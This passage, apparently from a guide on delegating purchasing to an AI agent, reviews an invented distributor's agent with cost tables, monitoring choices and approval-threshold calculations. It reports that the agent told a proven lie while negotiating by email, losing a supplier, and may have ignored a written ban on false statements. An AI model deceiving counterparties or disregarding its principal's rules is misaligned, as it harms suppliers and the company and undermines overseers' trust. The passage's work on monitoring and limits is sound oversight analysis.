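Narrowing a mandate requires much weaker evidence than widening one. One serious failure can justify a new limit immediately, while a new freedom can wait until the results of earlier decisions are in. Widening one limit at a time also helps. Otherwise the director will be in Anthropic's position, where the results have changed and there are several possible explanations.

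Petersson advises large companies to build a "shadow copy" and let an AI run it alongside the real business. On a small scale, this is a sensible way to test a wider mandate. The agent could choose among packaging bids for six months without the power to accept them, while the director made her own choices. The trial would cost some software fees and show her where she and the agent disagree. It wouldn't show her how suppliers behave once they know an agent can sign, so a successful shadow trial should lead to a small real one.

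### Reviewing the purchasing agent

The table gives invented results for the distributor's agent at the end of its first mandate, which covered $6 million of standard supplies. Prices fell by 1% on similar goods that the buyers still purchased themselves, so the company would probably have saved $60,000 without the agent.

| Item in the invented company | Amount |
|---|---|
| Savings compared with last year's prices | $290,000 |
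| Repayment to Northside Paper | −$6,000 |
| 24 extra late deliveries at $500 each | −$12,000 |
| Extra cost next year of replacing Northside | −$20,000 |
| **Result by the mandate's measure** | **$252,000** |
| Savings likely without the agent | −$60,000 |
| Monitoring | −$39,000 |
| The agent's software fees | −$12,000 |
| Vendor's warranty | −$10,000 |
| Buyers' time freed, 250 hours at $120 | +$30,000 |
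| **Gain from delegating** | **$161,000** |

The agent missed its $300,000 target but passed the $240,000 defined in the mandate as a good result. Even after the other costs, delegating was clearly worthwhile. The comparison with the buyers' own purchases is the least reliable figure in the table, because the buyers may have kept the goods that were hardest to save on. Choosing at random which goods they keep next year would make the comparison fairer.

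Residual loss doesn't get its own line because the agent's poor choices have already reduced the gain. The director still needs to estimate it to judge whether different limits or more monitoring would be worth the cost. The late deliveries and the loss of Northside cost $32,000. In his monthly reviews, the senior buyer wrote down his own choices before seeing the agent's, and his choices suggest that the agent missed another $18,000 in savings. Residual loss is therefore about $50,000, and adding $39,000 for monitoring and $10,000 for the warranty brings agency costs to about $99,000.

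Suppose she considers adding two hours a week of reading the agent's emails, at $12,480 a year, to prevent another loss like Northside, which cost $20,000. Even if the agent told one such lie every year, the reading would pay for itself only if it caught the lie more than 62% of the time. Having software hold every email that mentions a rival offer is cheaper and more reliable.

She can also reconsider the $5,000 approval threshold. During the year she reviewed 1,040 large orders and found ten that were wrong. She caught 42 of the 52 wrong orders that the IT manager planted as tests, or about 80%, so the true number was probably 12 or 13, about 1.2%. The $5,000 threshold was calculated using an error rate of 2.5%, and the same formula gives about $10,400 at the lower rate. But ten errors are few enough that the true rate could be as high as 2.2%, which would put the threshold at $5,700, so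 she settles on $7,500.

| Part of the invented mandate | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering standard supplies | About 1.2% of large orders were wrong | Widen: raise the approval threshold to $7,500 for three months |
| Moving orders between existing suppliers | 96.3% of deliveries were on time, but the latest changes haven't been through a winter | Keep |
| Negotiating by email | One proven lie, which lost a supplier | Narrow: software holds any email that mentions a rival offer |
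| Buying cleaning supplies | Saves $6,000 a year but takes a fifth of the agent's actions, and so about $7,800 of monitoring | Withdraw the goal: reorder from the present supplier by a fixed procedure |

Some of her colleagues will object to giving more freedom to an agent that lied. They have a point, because the lie is evidence that the agent may not follow written rules, in negotiation or elsewhere. But software enforces the order limits, so widening them relies less on the agent's obedience. Suppose the IT manager also found that the ban on false statements had dropped out of the model's working text before the agent wrote to Northside. The company can fix that by having the software reinsert the ban before each email. If he instead found that the model still had the ban and ignored it, or found no cause, she should leave the threshold at $5,000 and keep the agent out of negotiations.

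With the higher threshold, perhaps ten orders a week no longer need approval. The senior buyer checks those orders afterwards for the three months, about 130 in all. At the present error rate, one or two should be wrong. If he finds four or more, the threshold goes back to $5,000.
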